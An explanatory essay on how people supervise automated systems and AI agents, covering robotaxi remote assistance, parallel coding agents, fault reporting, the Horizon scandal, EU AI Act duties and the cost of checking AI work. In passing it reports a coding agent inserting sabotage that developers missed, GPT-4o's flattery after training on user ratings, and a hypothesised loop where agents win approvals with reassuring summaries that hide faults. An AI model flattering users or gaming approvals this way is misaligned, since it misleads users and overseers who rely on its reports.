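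Any comparison also has to allow for the effect of having a person in the car. A reporter for Understanding Robots, in *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service*, had a nearly faultless ride in a Tesla in California but discounted it, because a car can drive more confidently when a person is there to catch its mistakes. A company therefore can't learn how its cars perform when one person supervises forty of them by watching cars that each have their own supervisor.

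### Several AI agents at once

Programmers have also come to supervise several systems at once, though no manager assigned them to. An AI agent takes minutes to finish a task, so a programmer waiting for one can start another.

For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 researchers, engineers and managers at their own organisation, Microsoft, who regularly ran agents in parallel. Eight usually ran three sessions at once, and most ran between two and four. The most each had ever run ranged from three to eight, although one also described handing small, separate jobs to 20 agents in the cloud. One who ran five or six said he was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". In Olsen and Goodrich's terms, he had reached his fan-out. The participants were enthusiasts chosen for their experience, so three is probably a high figure for programmers in general.

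People had trouble switching between agents. They didn't notice when an agent stalled or needed input, forgot what each window was doing, and struggled to resume work after an interruption. They compensated with written logs, home-made dashboards and extra screens. An agent waiting for input in a hidden window can sit idle for an hour before anyone notices, whereas a hospital robot that stops in a corridor is visible.

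Long and colleagues built a tool for supervising several agents, with a planning screen, a log for each agent and a dashboard showing which ones needed attention. Sixteen developers did matched sets of short coding tasks with and without it. With the tool they completed tasks at a 63% higher rate, ran one more agent at their busiest moment and reported less switching, and 14 of the 16 preferred it to their usual arrangement. They did not feel significantly more in control or significantly more successful at redirecting an agent that had gone wrong, though a study of 16 people could have missed a modest improvement. Still, the pattern is plausible, because a dashboard shortens the time it takes to find out which agent needs help but not the time it takes to judge the work.

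That second part is the larger one. Long and colleagues cite measurements showing that coding agents produce text six to nine times as fast as an adult reads. A supervisor who read everything would need at least six minutes for each minute of an agent's writing, and the fan-out would be less than 1.2. Anyone who runs three agents is therefore skimming or relying on tests and summaries. That may be reasonable, but it makes faults easier to miss. Long and colleagues also cite a study of more than 100 developers working with coding agents, in which 94% failed to notice sabotage that the agent had inserted.

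*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, found that 83% thought agents reduced their workload. Half of all respondents thought so and also rated at least five supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Tracking changes across files, sessions or agents was among the hardest, with 58% rating it that way. Agents can reduce developers' workload and still leave them with demanding supervision because they take over writing code but not keeping track of it.

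### "AI brain fry"

In March 2026, Bedard, Kropp and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group published *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, based on a survey of 1,488 full-time workers at large US companies. They named the strain "brain fry" and defined it as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. Among those who used AI, 14% said they had experienced it at some point, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). People described a buzzing feeling, mental fog, slower decisions and headaches, and some had to step away from the computer.

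Overseeing AI seems to be the tiring part of working with it. Fortune (2026) reported that a high degree of oversight was associated with 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. According to Big Medium, productivity rose as workers used up to three AI tools and fell when they used more.

The survey can't show that oversight caused the fatigue, because people with demanding jobs may both be given more tools and be more tired. People also judged their own fatigue, and when a question describes a condition and asks whether you have ever had it, some people will say yes too readily. The drop after three tools doesn't mean that nobody can supervise four agents, since a person can run ten copies of one tool. ITPro gives fatigue rates of 26% for marketing, 18% for software development and about 9% for managers. If the number of agents were the main cause,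 software developers might be expected to have the highest rate, since they took up parallel agents early. Marketing staff may be using a wider range of tools, but that is a guess.

Julie Bedard, one of the researchers, told Fortune that people were getting much more done but felt there were "too many decisions to make". The fan-out formula leaves out this strain because it counts only a supervisor's time. The hospital's helper, with ten robots, would deal with about 133 separate problems in an eight-hour shift. At three minutes each, the helper would have some time left over, but very possibly no mental capacity to spare by the afternoon. Remote-assistance firms differ on how much rest the work needs. May Mobility, a robotaxi company, gives its agents ten minutes off for every 75 worked, while Aurora's agents work 12-hour shifts with lunch and other breaks.

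### The case for high ratios, and the day everything stops

Human attention is a better reason than saved wages for giving each person many machines. People are poor at watching one reliable system for hours and better at noticing things that happen often. A remote agent's work, answering real calls all day, suits human attention much better than a safety driver's. If the system calls only when it needs help, and improvements make the calls rarer, one person can properly cover more machines every year. Halving the rate of calls from the hospital's robots would raise the fan-out from ten to 19. A big pool of agents also wastes less time than many small ones, for the same reason that the two helpers did better together.

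This depends on the system calling for help when it needs it. Waymo's agents don't watch the cars, so a car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one may drive into it. According to AutoSpies' account of Waymo's recall filing, its cars had 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November 2026, none of which caused a collision. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes another car trying to drive past a moving police roadblock. Waymo responded by taking every car off the highways until the software could handle such situations, rather than by adding remote staff.

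That fault affected the whole fleet at once, but the queue calculation behind the high ratio also assumes that each robot's trouble is separate from the others'. If the hospital's network goes down and all ten robots stop together, the last one gets moving after half an hour, and adding robots and helpers in the same proportion doesn't shorten that wait. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, groups of Waymo cars sat motionless at intersections. Thubron, in *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team*, reports Waymo's explanation that a spike in requests had overwhelmed its remote assistance. Tesla presented the episode as evidence for its own service, but its cars in California had drivers in them, and supervision is very hard to overwhelm when each person has only one car.

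Staffing for such a day would be expensive. If something stopped 3,000 cars and each needed two minutes of a person's time, 70 agents would take 86 minutes to clear the queue. Clearing it in ten minutes would take 600 agents, or one for every five cars, and most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, handles smaller overloads by tracking how busy its remote staff are and, if they are stretched, calling in more of them, moving work to another centre or making fewer cars available to passengers. That works when the overload builds gradually. In a blackout the cars are already on the road, so they need to be able to get out of the way without a person's help.

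## Reporting a fault and getting it fixed

A remote operator who guides a robotaxi round a closed lane solves the problem only for that car. The next car will have the same software and get stuck in the same place until a developer changes something. A report of the fault has to reach someone who can fix it, and the change has to reach the people who use the system. This feedback loop can break at any point without anyone noticing.

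### One report from start to finish

Suppose the invoice agent from the earlier calculations enters a bill from a Dutch supplier as €1.25. The invoice reads €1.250,00, because the Dutch put a point between thousands and a comma before the cents, so the firm owes 1,250 euros. The agent's supervisor corrects the entry and might write this to the developer:

> The agent is getting invoices wrong again. It was fine last month. Please sort this out.

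The developer can only write back with questions. A better report would be:

> On 3 November, version 4.2 of the agent entered the attached invoice as €1.25 instead of €1,250.00. This supplier writes the amount as 1.250,00. I tried three more of their invoices and got the same kind of error each time. The agent gets the amount right for suppliers who write 1,250.00. I corrected all four entries by hand before we paid anyone, but I haven't looked for older errors.

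From this report the developer knows what happened, what should have happened, which version and document to look at, and how to make the fault happen again. The report's last sentence is a warning that there may be wrong entries nobody has found. Trying three more invoices took most of the extra effort and was the most valuable part. Nicolas Bettenburg and colleagues surveyed developers and users of three large open-source projects for *What Makes a Good Bug Report?* (2008). Developers rated the steps for repeating a fault as the most useful information, and reporters found them among the hardest to provide.

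The developer starts by reproducing the fault. The Dutch invoices fail every time, so this takes a minute. But many faults in AI agents are intermittent, because a language model can respond differently to the same request. A fault that appears in one run out of ten has a 59% chance of not appearing in five attempts, so a developer who stops there will dismiss most such reports. It takes 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault.

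The developer next checks for duplicate reports. Another customer may have complained that the agent "loses zeros", and a third that a Spanish supplier is chasing an underpayment. Merging these reports saves work, but the developer should keep the details of each, because the Spanish case shows that the problem is not confined to one country. If the lost zeros have a different cause and the developer merges that report by mistake, the zeros will still be missing after the fix and nobody will be working on them.

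The developer then ranks the fault against everything else to be fixed, usually by how much harm it does and how many people it affects. An underpaid supplier will complain and the firm can pay the rest, so this fault might rank in the middle. The reverse fault, which would turn €1,250.00 into €125,000, would rank at the top.

The developer has to test the new version on invoices that already worked as well as on the ones that failed. Treating every comma as a decimal mark, for example, would fix the Dutch invoices but break the British ones, turning 1,250.00 into 1.25. If the fault is intermittent, a few clean runs are weak evidence that it has been fixed, just as a few failed attempts to reproduce it were weak evidence that it didn't exist.

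Finally, the developer tells the person who reported the fault that it has been fixed. She can then stop checking Dutch invoices by hand, search for old errors, and write again if the fix hasn't worked. If nobody tells her, she may keep correcting entries that no longer need it, or stop too early because she assumes the fault has been fixed.

One driver whom Perry and Ammari interviewed did report a fault. His car jerked whenever it reached the gravel road to his house, and each time he pressed the button that sends a recording to the engineers. The car eventually behaved better after an update. He supposed that his recordings had helped, but he had no way to find out. The car never showed him what data it sent or whether anyone looked at it.

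### What each channel captures

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew and the controllers had different understandings of what the approach clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of clearance in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. They told United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

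This was one reason why the US set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. NASA runs it on behalf of the FAA, the aviation regulator, because NASA has no power to punish pilots. Pilots, controllers and mechanics submit reports voluntarily. Analysts read them, sometimes telephone the author for details, and then remove the names. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional breach of the rules if the person reported it within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes. The system therefore collects near misses, with the crew's own explanation of what they thought the aircraft was doing. Developers need that explanation to understand a mode error, and they can't get it from a flight recorder.

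Companies that build self-driving cars mostly keep their safety lessons to themselves, as United did in 1974. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed 12 people who worked with crash and near-crash records at such companies. The interviewees regarded knowledge about safety as a competitive advantage. A well-prepared set of near misses is expensive to make, and a rival could learn from it how the company trains its software. Even sharing between teams in the same company was political. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest a shared simulator in which companies could describe a dangerous road situation without revealing how their own cars handle it. The same approach would have worked for the Virginia mountain, since a warning about the clearance needed no trade secrets.

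Regulators can require companies to report some information. California, for example, has had companies that test self-driving cars report their disengagements each year, meaning the times when the software failed or the driver had to take over for safety. Companies have to decide which takeovers meet that definition, and the reports can leave out a fault if the driver chose to wait and see whether the car would recover.

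The crash-reporting order that the US federal road safety regulator issued in 2021 covers crashes in vehicles with automated driving. For Level 2 systems such as Tesla's, a crash can count if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a company can't avoid reporting a crash just because the software handed back control at the last moment. The order doesn't cover near misses. Sandhaus and colleagues add that official forms rarely capture the underlying causes, and that even the most comprehensive public crash datasets lack details such as the exact time and the speed on impact.

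The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires medical device manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, usually within 30 days. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, while individual doctors and patients may choose to report. These reports depend on someone connecting the harm to the device. If an AI tool and the doctor both miss a growth during a colonoscopy, the patient may develop cancer years later, and nobody is likely to file a report about the tool.

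| Channel | Who reports | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's aviation reports | Crews and controllers, by choice | Near misses and the crew's explanation | Whatever the crew didn't notice |
| California's disengagement reports | Companies testing cars | Failures and necessary takeovers | Faults the driver let pass |
| US crash-reporting order | Manufacturers and operators | Crashes | Near misses |
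| FDA device reports | Manufacturers and hospitals by law, others by choice | Harm and malfunctions that someone linked to a device | Harm that nobody linked to it |
| Feedback buttons | Users | A quick verdict, sometimes with a recording | The reason for the verdict |
| Automatic logs | Nobody has to | Whatever the system recorded doing | Whether it was the right thing to do |

Logs don't depend on anyone's attention or goodwill, but they don't always reveal a fault. The invoice agent's log would show that it read an invoice, entered €1.25 and finished without an error. After the crash in Tempe, investigators could see from the car's data that the software had kept changing its classification of Elaine Herzberg, but they knew to look because the crash had killed her. Logs are best at explaining a fault that a person has already noticed, so they work much better together with user reports.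 A button that attaches the last minute of the log to a one-sentence report from the user would cost little to build and give the developer both.

### What the EU's AI Act will require

The European Union has put some of this into law. Its AI Act, adopted in June 2024, places duties on "providers", who develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and "deployers", the organisations that use them at work. The duties described here apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The first set of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of these duties. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

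The amended text, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives deployers these duties:

- They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- They must monitor the system according to its instructions and pass relevant information to the provider.
- If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk, as the Act defines it, they must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and stop using it.
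- If they identify a serious incident, they must inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.
- They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as they control them.

Providers must build systems that can record such logs, and must collect and analyse performance data for as long as a system is in use. They must report a serious incident to the authorities as soon as they establish a likely link with the system, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days if somebody has died, and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They must then investigate and correct the fault, but they must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes.

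According to the final text from the Council of the EU (2026), the deployers' duties and the rules on logs and human oversight apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with listed sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and policing. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

It is less clear whether providers must already report incidents. The postponement covers only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, while the providers' duties to monitor and report are in Chapter IX, which the amendment did not postpone. Those duties therefore seem to have applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed, so a provider could argue that it has no high-risk system to report on until December 2027, and few are likely to report voluntarily before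 then. The Act told the Commission to issue guidance on serious incidents by 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced only a draft, on 26 September. The template for providers' monitoring plans is now due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first of the postponed duties begin.

The Act will not cover most of the supervisors described so far. Cars come mainly under separate EU vehicle rules, and a coding agent or an invoice agent is probably not high-risk. The AI tool for colonoscopies probably is, but medical devices have their own incident rules, so the AI Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights. A system already on the market when the postponed rules begin is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems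 meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The incident rules also give the person who noticed the fault no right to an answer.

### Why people don't report faults

A legal duty to report doesn't help if the person who saw the fault has already worked around it and moved on. For *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (2003), Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson observed 26 nurses at nine American hospitals for about 240 hours and recorded how they responded to problems such as missing supplies, missing information or broken equipment. In more than nine cases out of ten, the nurse found a way to carry on caring for the patient and did nothing about the cause. For example, a nurse who ran out of linen might take some from another ward, leaving that ward short.

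Tucker and Edmondson gave reasons other than laziness why the nurses did not pursue the causes of problems. The nurses were proud of coping, and their managers valued them for it. Their shifts left no time to investigate, and the managers who could have removed a cause were seldom on the ward to hear about it. When a nurse did ask for help, she tended to ask a colleague she knew well, who could rarely change anything.

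The study was small, and few of the failures involved automation. But the nurses knew a researcher was watching, which should have made them more inclined to do things properly, so the true share of failures reported may be even lower. The finding also fits the pilots who kept awkward cockpits safe by using recipes and switching features off. Workarounds are often the right response, because the patient needs a clean bed now, but they do harm when nobody goes on to report the fault.

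It can be rational for a busy person to use a workaround and not report the fault. Suppose the workaround takes a minute a week, a proper report takes 15 minutes, and one report in ten leads to a fix. Over a year of 50 working weeks, the report saves its author five minutes on average, which is less time than it took to write. If 200 other people have the same fault, it saves them an average of 1,000 minutes in total. The author would get the 15 minutes back only if at least 30% of reports led to a fix. People therefore report more faults to developers who fix more of them, and learn to stop reporting when they are ignored.

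Several of the 16 drivers in Perry and Ammari's study had useful feedback for the manufacturer but no obvious way to give it. One wanted the display to show more clearly how far the car was creeping forward during a lane change. Another could say exactly which left turns the car took too hesitantly. Most of the 16 had never tried to give structured feedback. One Chinese safety driver, whose car kept making the same mistake at the same intersection, could report faults, but his repeated reports had no visible effect.

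People also keep quiet because a report can draw attention to the person who makes it. At Uber, supervisors usually watched the video from inside a test car only after someone had reported a problem, so an operator who reported a close call was inviting them to check where she had been looking. Office workers face a milder version of this problem. Someone who reports that an AI agent sent a client the wrong figures has to explain who approved the email. NASA's system addresses this by promising confidentiality and a waived penalty, and it still receives tens of thousands of reports a year.

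### The Post Office's Horizon system

All these obstacles affect the person reporting the fault. But in the worst British case of a failed feedback loop, people reported the fault repeatedly, at great risk to themselves, and the organisation refused to believe them.

The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Independent postmasters ran most branches under contract, and the Post Office held them responsible for shortfalls. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), some Fujitsu employees had discovered before the system was installed that it could produce false data, showing a loss where there was none. Postmasters started complaining almost at once and continued throughout the life of the first version, which ended in 2010, and of its replacement. Members of Parliament took up their cause, but the Post Office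 "trenchantly resisted" the idea that Horizon ever produced false figures.

Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who leads the inquiry, found that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the first version could make such errors. He left the detailed evidence for this to later volumes. He concluded that, in practice, the Post Office kept up "the fiction that its data was always accurate".

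Around 1,000 people across the UK were probably convicted on evidence that included Horizon data, and another 50 to 60, perhaps more, were prosecuted but not convicted. The Post Office suspended thousands of postmasters, and about 10,000 people are eligible for compensation schemes run by the Post Office or the government. Families attribute 13 suicides to the false shortfalls. Williams could not establish the cause in each case but considered the connection a real possibility.

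The Post Office treated a postmaster's report as an admission that money was missing, rather than passing it to Fujitsu's engineers as a fault report. It then used Horizon's figures to demand the money, and in England and Wales it also prosecuted postmasters. From 2000, courts there presumed that a computer had been working properly unless there was evidence that it had not, and a postmaster had little chance of finding such evidence in a system that only Fujitsu could examine. Accepting one postmaster's account would have cast doubt on every earlier case, which probably gave the Post Office a strong reason not to look too closely.

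The postmasters' payments also hid the fault. Postmasters whom the Post Office suspended and later reinstated had usually accepted liability for the shortfall. Once a postmaster paid, the branch's accounts balanced again, just as they would have if the loss had been real. Paying was a workaround, like the nurse's borrowed linen, except that the Post Office imposed it and the postmaster bore the cost.

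The complaints should have counted as evidence of a software fault. Suppose an investigator initially thinks theft is nine times as likely as a software fault to explain a shortfall, and that 90% of honest postmasters with a false shortfall would call to complain about the computer, but only 10% of thieves would. Once a postmaster has complained, the two explanations are equally likely. These figures are invented, and a thief might complain as cover, but a complaint is still some evidence of a fault whenever honest people complain more often than thieves. Each similar complaint from an unconnected branch should have shifted the odds further towards a fault.

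In 2019, about 20 years after the first complaints, a High Court judge accepted the main arguments about Horizon made by a group of 555 claimants. The Post Office's chair, Nigel Railton, has since admitted in *We apologise unreservedly* that the Post Office "did not listen to postmasters". A third version of Horizon has been in use since 2017. Williams began the inquiry assuming that this version was much more robust than the earlier ones, but now thinks that assumption may not be wholly justified, partly because of evidence from the postmasters who use it.

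Better forms would not have helped at the Post Office, because the people who received the reports had a stake in the answer. Fault reports need to go to people who lose nothing by finding the system at fault, like the NASA analysts who read pilots' criticisms of autopilots. The EU's new AI duties would not have covered Horizon, because it was an ordinary accounting system.

### Ratings as training data

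Developers of AI models feed some feedback straight into training, where it changes the system without anyone seeing the feedback or diagnosing a fault. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, the developer scores them with several "reward signals", and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals may measure whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had, among other changes, added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward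 signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and the model can give an honest answer or a flattering one. The main signal scores them 0.8 and 0.5, and a signal based on users' ratings scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the rating signal has a quarter of the weight, the honest answer still wins, by 0.725 to 0.6. Suppose another change, tested separately, adds a second signal with the same scores and weight, and also passes its test. If both changes go into one update, the main signal keeps only half the weight, and the flattering answer wins by 0.7 to 0.65.

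OpenAI's checks before release failed for a related reason. None of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In a trial, a small share of users seemed to like the new model, as one would expect if it flattered them. Some of the company's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the trial results than to a vague worry from a few people, and released it. It later called this the wrong decision.

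The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to reduce the flattery, and began restoring the old version on Monday. It says it found the problem through early usage data and internal signals, including user feedback. Users' responses therefore helped both to cause the fault and to expose it, probably because they were responses of different kinds. A thumbs-up records that one person was pleased with one answer. Somebody has to read many answers, or get one absurd enough to complain about in words, to notice that a model flatters everyone.

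OpenAI admitted in a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since promised to block a release over behaviour problems even when the numbers look good, and to let some users volunteer to test models early. OpenAI's account is the only detailed one, and the company called it an early assessment. It did not publish how much each change contributed to the sycophancy, so the rating buttons may deserve less blame than they usually get. But the mechanism is general, because ratings measure whether people liked an answer, and people can't mark down an error they haven't noticed.

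### What takeovers and approvals teach

A safety driver's takeover is also a kind of rating, and just as ambiguous. It shows that the driver did not want to wait, and many of a careful driver's takeovers will turn out to have been unnecessary. If the developer trains the car to avoid whatever led to a takeover, the car will become too cautious in places where it was driving well. Engineers can tell which takeovers were needed by replaying each one in a simulator to see what the car would have done next, though this takes more work than counting them.

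Stretches without a takeover are just as misleading. Rafaela Vasquez once looked down for 26.5 seconds on the road where the crash later happened, and nothing in the car's driving data would have shown that the car was unsupervised. A developer who counts every mile without a takeover as a good mile would count that stretch too. Drivers may also teach a car their own bad habits. One of Perry and Ammari's interviewees wanted the software to be less strict about stop signs when no other cars were around. If enough owners press the accelerator at stop signs, a system that learns from them will start rolling through the signs.

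Mitchell and colleagues worry most about approvals of an AI agent's work. A tired supervisor accepts plans that read smoothly, including some that an alert one would refuse. If the developer treats every approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which are less tiring to read and get more approvals but make the next fault harder to see. This happens, even if nobody intends it, whenever the developer measures success by approvals that don't reliably indicate correct work that someone has checked.

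Suppose one agent explains its work in detail, 10% of its tasks contain a fault, and supervisors catch 80% of those. They approve the 90% of tasks that are sound and the 2% whose faults they miss, for an approval rate of 92%. A second agent writes brief, reassuring summaries. Of its tasks, 15% contain a fault, and supervisors catch only 20% of those. They approve the 85% that are sound and the 12% whose faults they miss, for an approval rate of 97%. Training on approvals would favour the second agent, although its supervisors miss six times as many faults.

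Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility, not as something they have observed. Developers can also train a model on other signals, such as whether its code passes tests, which limits the damage. But the April 2025 update shows that a company can train on a flawed signal while its own metrics improve, and careless approval is harder to detect than flattery because it leaves nothing odd to read. Mitchell and colleagues propose comparing approvals with an independent measure of how well people are checking. The planted errors that can keep reviewers alert would also provide this measure. If reviewers miss most of the errors a firm plants, the system's developer should not train on those reviewers' approvals.

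### Why counting reports misleads

The number of reports about a system depends on how often it fails, how many of the failures people notice, and how many of those they report, so it doesn't measure reliability alone, though people often use it to judge reliability. The table compares two invented agents that do the same amount of work.

| In one month | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10,000 | 10,000 |
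| Faults | 500 | 100 |
| Faults that someone notices | 100 (20%) | 80 (80%) |
| Noticed faults that someone reports | 10 (10%) | 40 (50%) |

Agent B gets four times as many complaints as Agent A but makes a fifth of the mistakes. Its users complain more because they can see what it has done and its developer answers them. Changes in the number of reports over time are just as hard to interpret. If A's developer halved the faults and also began answering reports, so that people reported 40% of the faults they noticed instead of 10%, reports would double from 10 to 20.

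Edmondson studied drug errors in hospital wards (*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, 1996). She expected the better-run teams to make fewer errors, but they had higher recorded rates. Her explanation was that nurses on those teams were more willing to admit and discuss mistakes. Punishing the wards with the most reports would therefore have penalized the better-run teams.

Official channels have the same weakness. NASA and the FDA warn against calculating rates from their databases, because reporting is incomplete and they don't know how many flights or procedures the reports are drawn from. Under the US crash order, a company whose cars automatically send back data after a collision will learn of minor crashes that another company never hears about, so its record will look worse. Disengagement counts are more dangerous, because a company can lower its figure by testing on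 easy roads or by asking its drivers to take over less often.

Reports are good evidence that a particular fault exists. One careful report about Dutch invoices is enough to start work, even if many other users reported nothing. To find out how often a system fails, somebody has to check a random sample of its work. In a random sample of 200 tasks from each agent, a careful checker would expect to find about ten faults from agent A and two from agent B. Chance could obscure this difference but would rarely reverse it. Checking 200 tasks at three minutes each takes ten hours.

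## Counting supervision against the time automation saves

A firm that advertises the time its agents save has probably not subtracted the ten hours spent checking their work. In some jobs most of the advertised saving remains after that subtraction, and in others none of it does.

### The account for one invoice

Suppose a clerk takes 12 minutes to enter an invoice by hand. With the invoice agent, she spends one minute handing over the document and three minutes checking the entry. One entry in ten is wrong and takes her 15 minutes to repair. That is longer than the original job, because she has to work out what the agent did and undo it before she can enter the invoice properly. Her account for each invoice is

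net saving = manual time − setup − checking − (share of faulty entries × repair time)

or 12 − 1 − 3 − (0.1 × 15) = 6.5 minutes.

Someone selling the agent might subtract only the setup time and claim that it saves 11 minutes per invoice. At one minute per invoice, the clerk could process twelve times as many as before, but she spends 5.5 minutes on each, so she can process about twice as many.

The saving falls to 2.6 minutes if 36% of the entries are wrong, and disappears at about 53%. A rate of 36% is plausible for some work. In *The Work AI Index 2026*, Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) report that workers say 36% of their AI sessions fail and need a full restart or substantial rework.

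### When checking is worth the time

So far the clerk has caught every mistake, which nobody does. Let q be the share of entries that are wrong, v the time a check takes, r the repair time, h the share of mistakes that a check catches, and c the cost in minutes of a mistake that gets through. If she never checks, mistakes cost qc per invoice on average. If she checks, she pays v for the check, qhr to repair the mistakes she catches and q(1 − h)c for those she misses. Checking is cheaper when

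v + qhr + q(1 − h)c < qc

which simplifies to

c > r + v/(qh)

If a check catches 70% of mistakes, the threshold is 15 + 3/0.07, or about 58 minutes. Mistakes that take less time than that to sort out later aren't worth looking for. If only 1% of entries are wrong, the threshold rises to about 444 minutes, nearly a full working day.

The table shows the net saving per invoice when one entry in ten is wrong.

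| Cost of a missed mistake | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes |
| 58 minutes | 5.2 minutes | 5.2 minutes |
| 2 hours | −1.0 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| 4 hours | −13.0 minutes | −0.3 minutes |

When a missed mistake wastes four hours, the clerk would do slightly better to enter the invoices by hand, even though checking prevents most of that waste. If she caught 90% of the mistakes in the same three minutes, the agent would save her about four minutes an invoice.

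A clerk whose agent gets only 1% of entries wrong should usually stop checking every entry. But if she checks none, she won't notice when an update pushes the error rate back up to 10%. Checking one invoice in twenty would take an average of nine seconds per invoice processed. Over 400 invoices, it would give her about a 77% chance of finding at least one mistake at the higher rate.

Someone also has to find some of the missed mistakes to learn how much harm they do. *The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026) points out that a harmful error can go undetected and use up no repair hours. If a firm counts only hours, automation will therefore appear to save the most time when none of its mistakes are found.

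### Hours that the account leaves out

Canale writes about the reviews that companies hold before they buy or release software. He counts every hour of human work, including hours spent maintaining the software and handling the cases it passes back to people. He also counts hours that move to another department or to a supplier.

The cases that software hands back are often the hard ones. In one of Canale's examples, people keep 20% of the cases, but those cases used to take twice the average time, so they made up 40% of the work. If each now takes 50% longer, they take 60% of the old hours. A system that handles 80% of cases by itself then saves at most 40% of the labour, before counting the time spent checking its output.

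Time spent supporting software matters most when the software handles little work. Canale imagines a team that does 100 reviews a month, each of which used to take 24 hours. Five are of a rare kind and 95 of a common kind, and the software for each kind needs 66 hours of support a month. Human work on the common reviews falls from 2,280 hours to 820. On the rare ones it rises from 120 hours to 174, because the 66 hours of support are spread over only five reviews. These figures are illustrations, and a firm would need its own records to know which of its tasks are like the rare reviews.

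The time a task would take by hand can also mislead. Anthropic surveyed its own staff in August 2025 and found that 27% of the work they did with its model Claude would not otherwise have happened. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that isn't very important to the project. If the dashboard took an hour and would have taken a day by hand, the researcher has spent an hour on something that may or may not be worth it, rather than saved a day.

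### What workers say they save

Most figures on time saved are self-reported. Between December 2025 and January 2026, Hinds and colleagues surveyed 6,000 full-time workers in the US, the UK and Australia who did most of their work on a computer. The workers said AI automation saved them about 11 hours a week. They also spent 6.4 hours a week on what Hinds and colleagues call botsitting, the work of making AI usable: 2.3 hours giving the tools context, 2.2 supervising their output, 1.7 debugging, and 0.2 cleaning up and switching between tools. Only 13% said their organisation was performing significantly better because of AI.

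It is unclear whether the 11 hours are gross or net of botsitting. Hinds and colleagues write that botsitting swallows the gains, which makes sense only if the figure is gross. Workers would then keep 4.6 hours. The figure may not be a measure of time. The same workers said that AI automated 27% of their output, and 27% of a 40-hour week is 10.8 hours, so the 11 hours could be that share converted into time. But a worker asked about time saved may well have already subtracted the time spent on corrections, in which case subtracting botsitting would count it twice.

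Other items in the survey widen the uncertainty. Botsitting was 37% of the time people spent with AI, which implies a total of about 17 hours a week. Learning the tools and building agents took another 27%, or 4.7 hours. If the 11 hours are gross, and this time is subtracted along with botsitting, the net saving is roughly zero. If they are already net, the saving is 11 hours. The survey doesn't show which is right, so quoting either number alone would be a mistake.

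The survey's publisher, Glean, sells workplace AI and argues that AI should be grounded in a company's own information. Reports of large time savings and complaints that other tools lack context both help it sell its products, though that doesn't make the answers false. Hinds and colleagues acknowledge that people's recall is unreliable and that the sample leans towards senior staff, technology firms and heavy users of AI. The 13% is also weak evidence, because few employees can see how their whole organisation is performing, and "significantly better" excludes modest gains.

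A second survey has similar results and the same weakness. In *AI at Work* (2026), by the consultancy BCG, 52% of 8,989 regular AI users said they saved at least eight hours a week, including 60% of leaders and 42% of white-collar staff who manage nobody. Leaders may save more because of the kind of work they do. Another possibility is that junior staff check what leaders produce with AI, and nobody reports those hours in the survey.

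There is good reason to doubt such answers, because researchers have compared them with a clock.

### Timing software developers

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it.

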